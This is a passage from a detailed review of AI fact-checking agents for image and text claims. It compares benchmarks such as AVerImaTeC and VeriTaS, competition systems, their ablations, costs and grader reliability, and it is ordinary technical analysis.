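This result is notable because three of the four researchers, Mark Rothermel, Marcus Rohrbach and Anna Rohrbach, had helped to create DEFAME and had no reason to make it look bad. However, much of the difference comes from videos, and Braun and colleagues had designed DEFAME for text and images. With Claude Opus 4.6, the error on video claims was 0.411 for DEFAME and 0.210 for simple search. The gap was much smaller on image claims, and each system was run only once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Another specialised system, Loki, did far worse, with errors between 1.1 and 1.6.

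The simple version is also close to being an agent, because the model writes its own queries, reads the results and can search again. The comparison is therefore mainly between a newer model that can organise its own search and one that must follow DEFAME's six stages.

#### Good scores without searching

Some models did surprisingly well on the new claims without any search. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 81.1% of them correctly, while always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. The fact-checks could not have been in its training data. But as He and colleagues found, some new claims concern old facts, and a model can also reject a claim because it sounds unlikely.

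The rewritten claims could offer another shortcut if agents can recognize them by their style. Rothermel and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on 147 true claims in their original wording with results on 300 rewritten ones. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. GPT-5.2 had lower error on the rewritten claims (0.460 compared with 0.577) but also lower accuracy (66.3% compared with 71.4%). These results show no clear sign of a shortcut, though a system trained on these claims might still find one.

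Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a strong tendency to call claims false, with an error of 1.210 on true claims and only 0.049 on false ones. It would therefore have looked like an excellent fact-checker on a benchmark made up mostly of refuted claims. With search, its error on true claims fell to 0.643, still much higher than its 0.132 on false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 with search was more balanced, with an error of 0.161 on true claims and 0.202 on false ones.

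#### What happens after a model's cutoff

To study the effect of a claim's age, Rothermel and colleagues also tested the models on 2,500 claims spread evenly from 2020 to early 2026. Without search, the average error rose from about 0.6 for claims from before a model's cutoff to more than 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. Claims with videos also became more common over this period, but they cannot fully explain the increase, because the error rose for text-only claims too.

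He and colleagues object that claims may have changed in other ways over time and cite earlier research that found no sudden drop at the cutoff. Their comparison avoids this problem by using claims from the same three months. The two methods have different weaknesses but lead to the same conclusion, which makes it more likely that memory raises scores on old claims.

How much memory helps agents is less clear, since they can search. Gemini 3 Flash with search had an error of 0.158 over the whole period and 0.275 on the newest quarter, as expected if memory still helped. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with errors of 0.305 over the whole period and 0.183 on the newest quarter. Rothermel and colleagues don't explain this. The results come from single runs, and a repeat would show whether Claude Opus 4.6 is really better at checking new claims than old ones.

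### Tests of the newest models

Published tests of agents on image claims lag behind model releases, and none of the tests described here used the strongest models available in December 2026. Wang and colleagues' October 2026 test of EviScene is one of the most recent, but EviScene judges pictures without captions.

Other recent studies cover only part of the task. *OpenFC* (2026) tests how well agents search for and weigh evidence, but not how well they trace photographs. On a set of claims with three possible verdicts, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 65.2% when it could use tools, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.48. Even with tools, it correctly identified only 9.3% of the claims with conflicting evidence.

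*SciTrue* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on a task that requires reading images. They must decide whether a figure or table from a scientific paper supports a claim. The models receive the figure or table with the claim, so they don't have to find evidence.

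## What happens when the evidence is graded as well as the verdict?

A system can give the right verdict without finding any good evidence, because it has memorized the claim or because "refuted" is usually a safe guess. AVerImaTeC, the benchmark on which VILLAIN, ADA-AGGR and AIC CTU competed in early 2026, counts a verdict only if the system also found enough of the evidence that human annotators had collected for the claim.

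### Where the claims and the evidence come from

In *AVerImaTeC*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned 2,353 fact-checking articles into 1,297 image-text claims. They left out claims whose image played no part in the check. They also left out claims with manipulated images, so the results don't show how well a system would handle an edited picture like the one of Alice Weidel.

Twenty paid annotators in the United States and Britain worked in stages, with a different person at each stage:

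1. The first annotator rewrites the claim so that it makes sense without the article.
2. The second turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answers, using only web pages from before the date of the claim.
3. The third sees the claim, questions and answers, but not the article, and gives a verdict.
4. If this verdict differs from the second annotator's, two more people revise the evidence and judge the claim again.

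About 15% of the claims needed the extra round, and Cao and colleagues discarded those on which the annotators still disagreed.

One claim, from a Facebook post of August 2020, was that a photograph showed Kamala Harris with her parents and that she "is not a black American". The annotators recorded five pieces of evidence:

- The picture dates from 2016.
- Harris's mother died in 2009.
- The people beside Harris are two supporters at a gala in 2016.
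- Her parents are Jamaican and Indian.
- Someone with such parents can be a black American.

Neither of the first two facts refutes the claim alone, but together they rule out that the picture shows both her parents.

To test the annotations, Cao and colleagues had a new group annotate 100 of the claims again. The new questions and answers covered 74.7% of the original ones. Even people working from the same fact-check don't collect quite the same evidence, so a system could score much less than 100% and still be doing well.

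The two groups' agreement on verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.74 by Randolph's kappa and 0.45 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Randolph's kappa assumes that someone guessing would pick each of the four verdicts equally often. Fleiss' kappa assumes that they would pick "refuted" as often as the annotators did, so agreement on that verdict raises the score less. Both figures are consistent with the groups having agreed on about 81 of the 100 claims.

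### How the score works

For each claim, a system submits a verdict, a justification and up to ten pieces of evidence. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, then compares this evidence with the annotators' evidence, which serves as the reference. If the text of a reference item matches and the item includes an image, the model also rates how similar the submitted image is, from 0 to 10. A rating below 8 cancels the match. The evidence score is

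e = reference items matched / all reference items

The AVerImaTeC score is the share of claims for which the verdict is right and e is at least 0.3.

If a system gives the right verdict and matches one piece of evidence, the verdict counts when the claim has three reference items (e = 0.33) but is marked wrong when it has four (e = 0.25).

| Reference items | Matches needed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 |
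| 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 |

The test claims have an average of 3.1 reference items, so one or two matches are usually enough to meet the threshold, and its exact value matters a lot. In the dataset paper, the best version of Cao and colleagues' own system with Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 0.17 at a threshold of 0.3 but only 0.10 at 0.4, where a claim with three items needs two matches instead of one.

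The rule also doesn't depend on which items match. For the Harris claim, a system could pass by submitting the year her mother died and her parents' origins, with nothing about when or where the photograph was taken. Irrelevant evidence carries no penalty as long as it fits within the ten items. But a system that refutes a claim with good evidence the annotators didn't use may get no credit, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

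### What the requirement changes

Jung and colleagues ran VILLAIN with six backbones on the 152 claims of the development set, which teams used to tune their systems, and reported results with and without the evidence requirement:

| Backbone | Accuracy of the verdict alone | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 90.8% | 0.634 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.2% | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.8% | 0.532 |
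| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.2% | 0.420 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 76.3% | 0.272 |

An accuracy of 90.8% is lower than a system would get by always answering "refuted", because 92.8% of these claims are refuted. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B were equally accurate on verdicts, but their scores were ten points apart when the evidence was graded too.

Finding the evidence is also the hardest part for simpler systems. Gemini-2.0-Flash got 82% of its verdicts on the test set right when Cao and colleagues gave it the annotators' evidence. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, together scored 0.78 with the same evidence and 0.02 when they could not search. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap on RW-Post.

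The 82% is less impressive than it seems, because answering "refuted" every time would be correct for 78.1% of the test claims. But Gemini-2.0-Flash also correctly labelled 92% of the supported claims and 52% of those without enough evidence. It correctly labelled none of the claims with conflicting evidence.

### The results of the competition

Cao and colleagues gave the teams a stored collection of web pages for each claim, so that nobody had to pay for searches. A typical test claim came with about 1,400 readable pages found by text search but only about 22 found by reverse image search. The researchers searched with the claim and the annotators' questions and answers, and added the pages the annotators had cited. They also searched for similar people and events to include misleading material.

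Each system had to pick a few useful pages from the many in the collection. But as with AVeriTeC, the collection includes the evidence needed, so the same systems might score lower on the open web.

These are the results on the 352 test claims. The leaderboard lists VILLAIN under its team name, HUMANE. The last column converts each score into a number of claims.

| System | Evidence score | AVerImaTeC score | Claims that counted |
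|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 0.536 | **0.5455** | 192 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.463 | 0.5369 | 189 |
| AIC CTU | 0.325 | 0.3466 | 122 |
| XxP | 0.270 | 0.2557 | 90 |
| REVEAL | 0.277 | 0.2358 | 83 |
| fv | 0.163 | 0.1591 | 56 |
| Baseline | 0.171 | 0.1136 | 40 |

VILLAIN beat ADA-AGGR by three claims, which is effectively a tie because each score has a margin of error of about five points. The lead of both systems over AIC CTU is much too large to be chance.

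The top two had been far apart on the development set, where VILLAIN scored 0.645 and ADA-AGGR scored 0.454. On the test set, VILLAIN lost ten points and ADA-AGGR gained eight. Neither team explains these changes. The test set has newer claims and more true ones, and its stored collection is about twice as large per claim, so a system tuned on the development set could easily do better or worse there.

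### What the leading systems did differently

Jung and colleagues, who developed VILLAIN, first repaired the stored collection. Many entries had a web address but no text, and others contained only menus, cookie notices or login pages. They downloaded these pages again with a program that controls a real browser, which many websites are less likely to block. This increased the average number of pages with text from 1,429 to 1,789 per test claim.

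The program then cut the pages into passages of 2,048 characters and selected the 100 closest in meaning to the claim. A second model ranked these more carefully and kept ten, and the program added the passages just before and after each one. This added context can matter because a cut may separate a caption from its date.

Cao and colleagues name better downloading as the first lesson of the competition, though its measured benefit was small. On the development set, the repaired collection raised VILLAIN's score by 1.6 points with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 2.7 with Qwen3-VL-32B and 3.3 with Qwen3-VL-8B, a gain of two to five claims.

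#### Using every search method

ADA-AGGR's developers focused on a different weakness. The baseline picks one tool for each question, and a wrong choice can ruin the answer. In the dataset paper, the baseline's Qwen version tried to answer 30% of its questions from the image alone, while human annotators did so for about 2.5% of questions in the test set.

Upravitelev and colleagues removed the choice and ran three searches on every claim:

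- The text search uses BM25 to find 1,000 passages that share words with the claim, then ranks them by meaning and keeps five.
- The image search finds the three stored images most similar to the picture in the claim.
- The combined search finds three images using the picture, the text of the claim and a question about it.

Both searches for images use ColPali, a model that represents text and images in a form a program can compare directly. The backbone model, Gemini 3 Pro in the competition, then tries to answer the question from each image and discards irrelevant images.

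Upravitelev and colleagues removed one search at a time on the development set, using a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that they had trained on AVerImaTeC:

| Version | Evidence score | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|
| All three searches | 0.267 | 0.336 |
| Without the image search | 0.270 | 0.325 |
| Without the text search | 0.137 | 0.171 |
| Without the combined search | 0.090 | 0.118 |

The image search was almost redundant, but the text search and the combined search were essential. Without the combined search, the system answered "not enough evidence" for 69 claims, although only six had that label. Removing this search did more damage than removing the text search, which is a little surprising because the annotators rarely used an image as an answer. The combined search may matter more because the backbone writes an answer about each image it keeps, so these images also add text to the evidence.

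In another attempt to improve the search, REVEAL has a language model invent snippets of possible evidence and uses them to search for real passages, according to Cao and colleagues. For the Harris photograph, such a snippet might be a caption naming the people at an event. A real caption would probably resemble this more closely than it resembles the false claim. But a wrong guess can send the search in the wrong direction. REVEAL's developers also found that it helped to choose image evidence with SigLIP2, a model that matches text to images.

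XxP, which made less use of images, came fourth and still scored more than twice as high as the baseline. According to *Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims* (Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues, 2026), it sorts its questions into those about the text and those about the image, but bases its verdict on written evidence alone.

Cao and colleagues also recommend using several reverse image search engines, and cite AIC CTU as an example. The advice is sensible, since one engine often finds nothing, but AIC CTU used only Google Lens, so it doesn't test the advice. Ullrich and Drchal left out the stored pages from the organisers' reverse image search because those pages had no web addresses to cite.

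#### How much the backbone contributed

The top three systems all used commercial models, and a change of model could matter more than any of these search methods. With the rest of ADA-AGGR unchanged, Upravitelev and colleagues measured these scores on the development set:

| Backbone | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.447 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.367 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on AVerImaTeC | 0.336 |
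| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.251 |

Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro added 14 points, but a newer or larger model isn't always better. The small Qwen model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in ADA-AGGR but scored 21 points below it in VILLAIN.

Training the Qwen model on AVerImaTeC made its score worse, probably because 95.3% of the training claims are refuted. The share of correct verdicts rose from 69.7% to 71.1%, but the model recognised only one of the four supported claims in the development set, down from three. Four claims are too few to prove much, but one would expect this change if the model had learned to answer "refuted" more often.

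### Results by verdict

The competition's test set has more variety. These are the AVerImaTeC scores for each verdict:

| System | Supported (49 claims) | Refuted (275) | Not enough evidence (21) | Conflicting evidence (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| XxP | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
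| REVEAL | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| fv | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Baseline | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The top three systems did better on supported claims than on refuted ones, so they were not simply calling everything false. But doing so would barely have lowered their overall scores. If VILLAIN had submitted the same evidence and always answered "refuted", it would still have scored about 0.45, well above AIC CTU. Ullrich and Drchal call the overall score problematic for judging systems meant for real use, because refuted claims dominate it.

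The baseline did best on the 21 claims without enough evidence, getting credit for four. ADA-AGGR got credit for one and VILLAIN for none. Cao and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the small number of such claims and partly to language models' difficulty with incomplete or contradictory evidence.

The grading may be another reason. When nobody could settle a claim, some of the reference evidence probably just states that no answer could be found. Under the grading prompt in the dataset paper, such a statement contradicts any specific fact, so a system that reports related facts and correctly concludes that they aren't enough could fail the evidence test. The baseline may have had an advantage because systems of its type often reply "No answer could be found". Nobody has published the verdicts on these claims without the evidence requirement, which would show how often the leading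 systems recognised that the claims couldn't be settled.

The seven claims with conflicting evidence are too few for a comparison. VILLAIN's 0.29 is two claims.

### Claims from after January 2025

To look into their concern that VILLAIN and AIC CTU might be answering questions from memory, Cao and colleagues split the test claims at January 2025, the knowledge cutoff of VILLAIN's backbone, Gemini-2.5-Pro:

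| System | 330 earlier claims | 22 later claims |
|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.530 | 0.636 |
| AIC CTU | 0.333 | 0.546 |
| XxP | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| REVEAL | 0.242 | 0.136 |
| fv | 0.149 | 0.273 |
| Baseline | 0.109 | 0.182 |

Most scores were higher on the later claims, where we would expect lower scores if memory had helped a lot. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find.

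However, 22 claims are too few to support a firm conclusion. VILLAIN was right on 16 of them, and the margin of error runs from about 52% to 87%, which includes its score on the earlier claims. Most systems improved, but this adds little evidence because they all checked the same 22 claims, and a few easy ones would have raised every system's score. The later claims may also have had a different mix of verdicts. The split therefore neither rules out an effect of memory nor shows that new claims are easier.

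A larger test of newer models on new claims would be more useful, but no later results on the test set seem to have appeared by December 2026.

### Whether the automatic grades can be trusted

The AVerImaTeC score is only as reliable as the model that grades the evidence. Cao and colleagues checked the model's grading with help from the five teams that had submitted papers. They took each team's evidence for 25 claims, and members of two teams rated each sample from 0 to 5 for how fully it covered the reference evidence and how relevant it was.

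The ratings were compared using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the samples. A value of 1 means identical orders, and 0 means no relationship between them.

| Compared | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| A person and the automatic grader | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The two human graders also disagreed a good deal, which limits how closely any automatic grader could match them. If their errors are independent and equally large, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with either of them (the square root of 0.50, the correlation between the two). The automatic grader's correlation was less than half that.

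This result could have been expected from the dataset paper, in which Cao and colleagues tested an earlier version of the grader, based on Gemini-2.0-Flash, on evidence written by people. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.33, though they described the method as aligning well. They also found that writing numbers as words lowered the evidence score by 11%, although the meaning stayed the same. That test covered only 20 claims.

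#### The problem with text-only evidence

The correlation between the grader's scores and people's scores was almost zero (0.06) for VILLAIN's evidence and 0.58 for REVEAL's. Each figure comes from about 25 samples, so the margin of error is large (around 0.4 for VILLAIN), but Cao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation.

VILLAIN submitted only text, but some reference items include the image from the claim, and under the rules a missing image can cancel a match. The human raters were also told to lower the coverage score for missing images, but they often decided that the text was enough. For example, if a written statement correctly identifies the people beside Kamala Harris, attaching the photograph from the post again adds no evidence.

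This explains only part of the problem, because the overall correlation for coverage is still weak without VILLAIN's samples, rising from 0.31 to 0.37. Ullrich and Drchal noticed that a version of AIC CTU that submitted no images scored closer to their other versions than they had expected, so it is unclear how much the image rule affects the scores.

The choice of grader may also matter. Upravitelev and colleagues graded ADA-AGGR themselves with Gemini-2.0-Flash and also reported grades from the official development leaderboard. With Gemini 3 Pro as the backbone, the AVerImaTeC scores were almost the same (0.447 in their own grading and 0.453 on the leaderboard). With the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B, the scores were 0.367 and 0.290, a difference of 0.077, which is larger than the gaps between several neighbouring systems in the final ranking.

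#### How far this affects the ranking

Cao and colleagues conclude that the human ratings largely agree with the ranking. They do for first place and for the lower places, but not for second and third:

| System | Average human rating for coverage (0 to 5) | Automatic evidence score, all test claims |
|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 4.0 | 0.536 |
| AIC CTU | 3.84 | 0.325 |
| ADA-AGGR | 3.5 | 0.463 |
| XxP | 2.36 | 0.270 |
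| REVEAL | 1.9 | 0.277 |

Human raters preferred AIC CTU's evidence to ADA-AGGR's, even though ADA-AGGR placed second in the competition's main results and AIC CTU placed third. This disagreement is easy to miss because the paper's table of human ratings lists the two ranks the other way round.

The human ratings can't simply replace the official ranking, because the rated samples were not typical of each team's work. Cao and colleagues chose them so that their automatic scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they did this separately for each team, the automatic grader gave similar scores to five sets of evidence whose quality people rated very differently, with averages from 1.9 to 4.0.

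VILLAIN's first place is plausible, since people also rated its evidence highest and the image rule can only have lowered its score. Its lead over ADA-AGGR is too small to show which system is better. AIC CTU's third place is the most doubtful. Its average evidence score was 0.325, barely above the threshold, so small changes in grading could determine whether many of its verdicts count. On the development set, rewording the same kind of evidence moved its score by eight points.

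## Do planning and repeated searching earn their cost?

An agent that plans its searches and repeats them is slower and more expensive than a system that searches once. Braun and colleagues measured what DEFAME gains in return by removing one part at a time and testing it again with GPT-4o. They measured time and model cost per claim only on VERITE:

| Version | MOCHEG | VERITE, true or false | ClaimReview2024+ | Time | Cost |
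|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 59.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% | 4 min 14 s | 13 cents |
| One round instead of up to three | 47.7% | 82.8% | 63.3% | 2 min 47 s | 10 cents |
| Fixed schedule instead of a plan | 58.7% | 83.0% | 68.0% | 5 min 11 s | 14 cents |
| No analysis before the verdict | 57.4% | 83.8% | 67.0% | 1 min 56 s | 10 cents |
| No images from the evidence in the analysis | 56.1% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 3 min 15 s | 10 cents |

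Limiting the agent to one round lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points on MOCHEG and 6.4 on ClaimReview2024+, but by only 1.1 on VERITE. Braun and colleagues ran the full agent three times, and its results had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on MOCHEG and 2.5 on ClaimReview2024+. The loss on MOCHEG is therefore much too large to be due to chance, and the loss on ClaimReview2024+ is probably real too.

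### Why more rounds helped on some benchmarks

The simplest reason is that the agent usually reached a verdict in its first round on VERITE, so the limit seldom mattered.

The kind of evidence probably also affects how much repeated searching helps. Every VERITE claim has a picture, and a second reverse image search on the same picture would return much the same pages. A text search is easier to improve because the agent can try other words. All of MOCHEG's claims are text only, as are 160 of the 300 claims in ClaimReview2024+.

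Part of the gain may also come from the scoring. If the one-round version answers "not enough information", that verdict is final, and on MOCHEG and ClaimReview2024+ it is wrong for any claim that fact-checkers settled. VERITE has no such label, so the agent has to guess, and a guess of "false" would be right about two thirds of the time. On MOCHEG, GPT-4o with no tools scored 53.7% and the one-round version scored 47.7%, which suggests that the one-round version often answered "not enough information".

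Later rounds give the model new evidence and two more chances to commit to an answer. Asking the model to judge the same evidence up to three times would separate the two effects. Braun and colleagues did not test this.

### What planning and each tool contribute

Replacing the planner with a fixed schedule, in which the agent uses every tool, lowered scores by at most 1.7 points. The largest drop, on ClaimReview2024+, was smaller than the usual variation between runs there. The average number of searches on VERITE rose from 2.2 to 5.2, and the text the model read grew from 48,000 to 70,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

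Planning therefore mainly saves searches. Braun and colleagues describe the extra time and expense without planning as significant, but in their own figures the difference is about one minute and one cent per claim. With only four tools, running all of them is practical. Planning would save more in an agent with many tools or expensive ones.

The value of each tool depends on the benchmark:

| Tool removed | MOCHEG | VERITE, true or false | ClaimReview2024+ | Cost on VERITE |
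|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% | 13 cents |
| Web search | 42.0% | 81.8% | 59.7% | 10 cents |
| Reverse image search | 58.2% | 73.7% | 64.0% | 8 cents |
| Image search by text | 57.8% | 81.4% | 63.7% | 11 cents |
| Geolocation | 58.3% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 11 cents |

Web search mattered most on MOCHEG and ClaimReview2024+, and reverse image search mattered most on VERITE. The small losses on MOCHEG from removing reverse image search and geolocation are a little surprising, because its claims have no pictures. The agent could have used these tools on pictures it found while checking a claim, but differences of about one point may also be due to chance.

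On VERITE, reverse image search added 5 cents per claim and about 10 percentage points of accuracy, so each additional correct verdict cost roughly 50 cents. The extra rounds added 3 cents per claim and 1.1 points, or nearly $3 for each additional correct verdict. Nobody has published these costs for MOCHEG, where the extra rounds helped much more but the agent probably also used them more often.

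### Competitive systems that searched only once

The results of the AVerImaTeC competition seem to contradict DEFAME's. ADA-AGGR ran each of its searches once and finished three claims behind the winner, VILLAIN. AIC CTU came third with a single call to its model.

Cao and colleagues class VILLAIN and fifth-placed REVEAL as iterative systems. But VILLAIN generated its questions only after finishing all its searches. None of the top three systems used its search results to guide further searches.

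This doesn't show that repeated searching is useless. The top three systems had different backbones and selected their evidence in different ways. REVEAL used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could explain its low rank whether or not iteration helped. Cao and colleagues note that no team compared iterative questioning with writing all the questions at once, and list this as an open question.

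The stored web pages also favoured systems that searched once. Because the organisers had searched with the annotators' questions and answers, the collection already contained the results of many useful follow-up searches. On the open web, a system would have to generate those searches itself.

### Comparisons with the same model

The most careful comparison so far, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), covers only text claims. It tests several ways of searching with one small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In every version, the model read at most eight passages before giving its verdict.

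| Method | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Single pass | Once, with the words of the claim |
| Gate | Asks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, searches for the missing fact, with up to three searches in total |
| Question list | Writes up to three questions first, then searches again for those still unanswered |
| Chain | Uses the answer to one question in the next search |
| Tool agent | Chooses its own searches, reads passages and decides when to stop, with up to six searches |

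The gate is the part most like DEFAME's loop. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate it with an invented claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. The first search might find that Mira founded Acme and was born in a town called Alder, but not which country Alder is in. The gate can detect this gap and generate a follow-up question to fill it.

The experiments used 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two sets based on Wikipedia, FEVER and FEVER 2.0. In the first experiment, the system searched small collections containing only evidence that annotators had selected. A single search gave the model all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so more searching could add little. None of the other methods improved accuracy, although they used two to nine times as many calls to the model. The chain lost 14 to 23 points, partly because the small model often failed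 to write its plans and answers in the required format.

In the second experiment, the system had to search all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of web pages for each claim. These are the results without the chain, which Pavlíček and colleagues left out:

| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | About 1 |
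| Gate | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Question list | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between two runs of the same method. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single pass, the model changed its verdict on 32 of the 293 claims, even though the input was identical for all but one claim and the model was set to give repeatable answers. Accuracy moved by 2 to 5 points on each dataset. If an ablation tests each version only once, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

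They then repeated the comparison without reloading the model between calls, which reduced this variation. The gate now corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, a gain of 1.0 to 4.3 points. The tool agent beat the single pass by 6 points on FEVER and 7 on AVeriTeC but was 3 points worse on FEVER 2.0, and all three differences could still be due to chance. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points below the single pass while making almost nine times as many calls. The margin of error runs from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, which rules out a large benefit on such claims.

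The extra searches had room to help, because in the first run the single pass failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had any. The gate completed the evidence for one more claim, and the question list for a net three more. The tool agent found complete evidence for 98 claims but passed it on to the final verdict for only 85, compared with 109 for the single pass. In 71 of its 293 investigations, it stopped because it was repeating an earlier action, much as DEFAME kept searching for the fishing net in almost the same words.

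These results may not apply to stronger models, which could write better follow-up searches. The AVeriTeC scores are also very low compared with the 66% that always answering "refuted" would have scored. The tool agent did best on AVeriTeC in both runs, and repeated searching should help most with real claims whose evidence is scattered across the web. A larger sample of such claims would show whether the gain is real.

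#### A stronger model with poor evidence

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test in which Claude Opus 4.8 could either give a verdict after the first search or ask for a second. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims to be checked against scientific abstracts.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
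|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A second search when the model asked for it | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Letting Claude search a second time added six correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and removed two on ClimateCheck. Claude asked for a second search on 25% of the AVeriTeC claims and 31% of the ClimateCheck claims. The gain on AVeriTeC may come from the extra passages rather than the repeated search, because the second search returned eight passages and the first only three. A single search for eight passages would have been a fairer comparison.

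Claude did best without any search, except when it was given the annotators' evidence. The search only matched words, and the passages it found seem to have led Claude to abandon many correct answers. On this benchmark, a second search recovered only part of the accuracy lost after the first. Memory may explain much of the 81.0%, since many AVeriTeC claims had been public for years.

#### How many rounds, and how much structure

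*Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension that checks text with GPT-4. Its developers tried one to six rounds of repeated searching and found that three gave the best F1 on both datasets, but that the first search mattered more than the repeats. DEFAME also has a limit of three rounds. A newer model might need fewer rounds or benefit from more.

Newer models may not need DEFAME's stages. As Rothermel and colleagues found on VeriTaS, three of them made smaller errors with a simple search tool, and they were also slightly more accurate:

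| Accuracy on claims from early 2026 | Simple search | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.2% | 83.6% |

The simple tool could also search repeatedly, so these results are evidence against DEFAME's fixed stages but not against repeated searching. Braun and colleagues designed those stages around GPT-4o, and no published ablation shows whether each stage improves a 2026 model's results.

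### Time and money per claim

DEFAME with GPT-4o took about four minutes and cost 13 cents per claim on VERITE, plus less than a cent for the searches. GPT-4o on its own took about six seconds, cost less than a cent and was 5.2 points less accurate. Running DEFAME with GPT-4o mini also brought its model cost below one cent, but made it much less accurate than GPT-4o without tools, so switching to a cheaper model was a much worse way to save money than leaving out the extra rounds.

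AIC CTU's single call to GPT-5.1 cost 1.3 cents, a tenth of DEFAME's model cost, partly because the model read about 11,000 tokens per claim, compared with DEFAME's 48,000. The rest of the difference comes from a lower price per token, since Ullrich and Drchal used OpenAI's Batch API, a discounted service for jobs that can wait. Reverse image search and downloads bring AIC CTU's total to between 1.6 and 6.6 cents for a claim with one picture. The two systems checked different claims, so these figures don't show how much accuracy the extra money buys.

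A system that searches only once can still be slow. ADA-AGGR took nearly eight minutes per claim with the Qwen3-VL 8B model that its developers had trained, even on a powerful graphics card (an Nvidia H100). Upravitelev and colleagues found that most of this time went into processing images, and that shrinking them first made the system up to 6.28 times as fast:

| Images shrunk by a factor of | Time per claim | AVerImaTeC score | Accuracy of the verdict alone |
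|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original size) | 475 seconds | 0.336 | 71.1% |
| 2 | 143 seconds | 0.334 | 68.4% |
| 4 | 86 seconds | 0.309 | 70.4% |
| 8 | 76 seconds | 0.331 | 64.5% |

They conclude that performance remained comparable. The AVerImaTeC score did, but the system got ten fewer of the 152 verdicts right with the smallest images. Shrinking the images by a factor of two achieved most of the reduction in running time, with four fewer correct verdicts. Shrinking could also hide small edits to a picture, and AVerImaTeC doesn't test for those.

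Another option was to keep only the best result from each of the two image searches, instead of the best three. This cut the time to 199 seconds without shrinking anything, and the AVerImaTeC score was slightly higher, at 0.351. Upravitelev and colleagues think even 76 seconds may be too slow for real use, but they processed one request at a time and expect that standard methods for running several together would help.

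How much an agent's cost matters depends on who uses it. Braun and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional takes about a working day to check a claim and write it up, so a few extra cents and minutes are trivial for a newsroom if they prevent even an occasional mistake. A social media platform that checked a million posts a day would pay about $130,000 daily at DEFAME's price and $16,000 at AIC CTU's lowest price. It would have good reason to search once for every post and pay for another round only when the first left the claim unresolved.

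## What mistakes do the agents make, and why?

Braun and colleagues examined 119 wrong verdicts that DEFAME had given on VERITE and ClaimReview2024+, and found five causes. They don't report how many errors each cause explains, only that confusion between similar labels was the most common. They also don't assign the errors to stages, but the agent's design and its published reports suggest where each kind begins:

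| Cause | What happens | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|
| Similar labels | The model picks a neighbouring verdict, such as "misleading" instead of "refuted" | Judge |
| Missing evidence | Three rounds of searching find too little | Plan and execute |
| Faulty reasoning | The model draws the wrong conclusion, for example by mixing up numbers | Develop or judge |
| Judging too early | The model settles on a verdict before it has enough evidence | Summarise, then judge |
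| Wrong reference label | The agent is right and the test is wrong | None |

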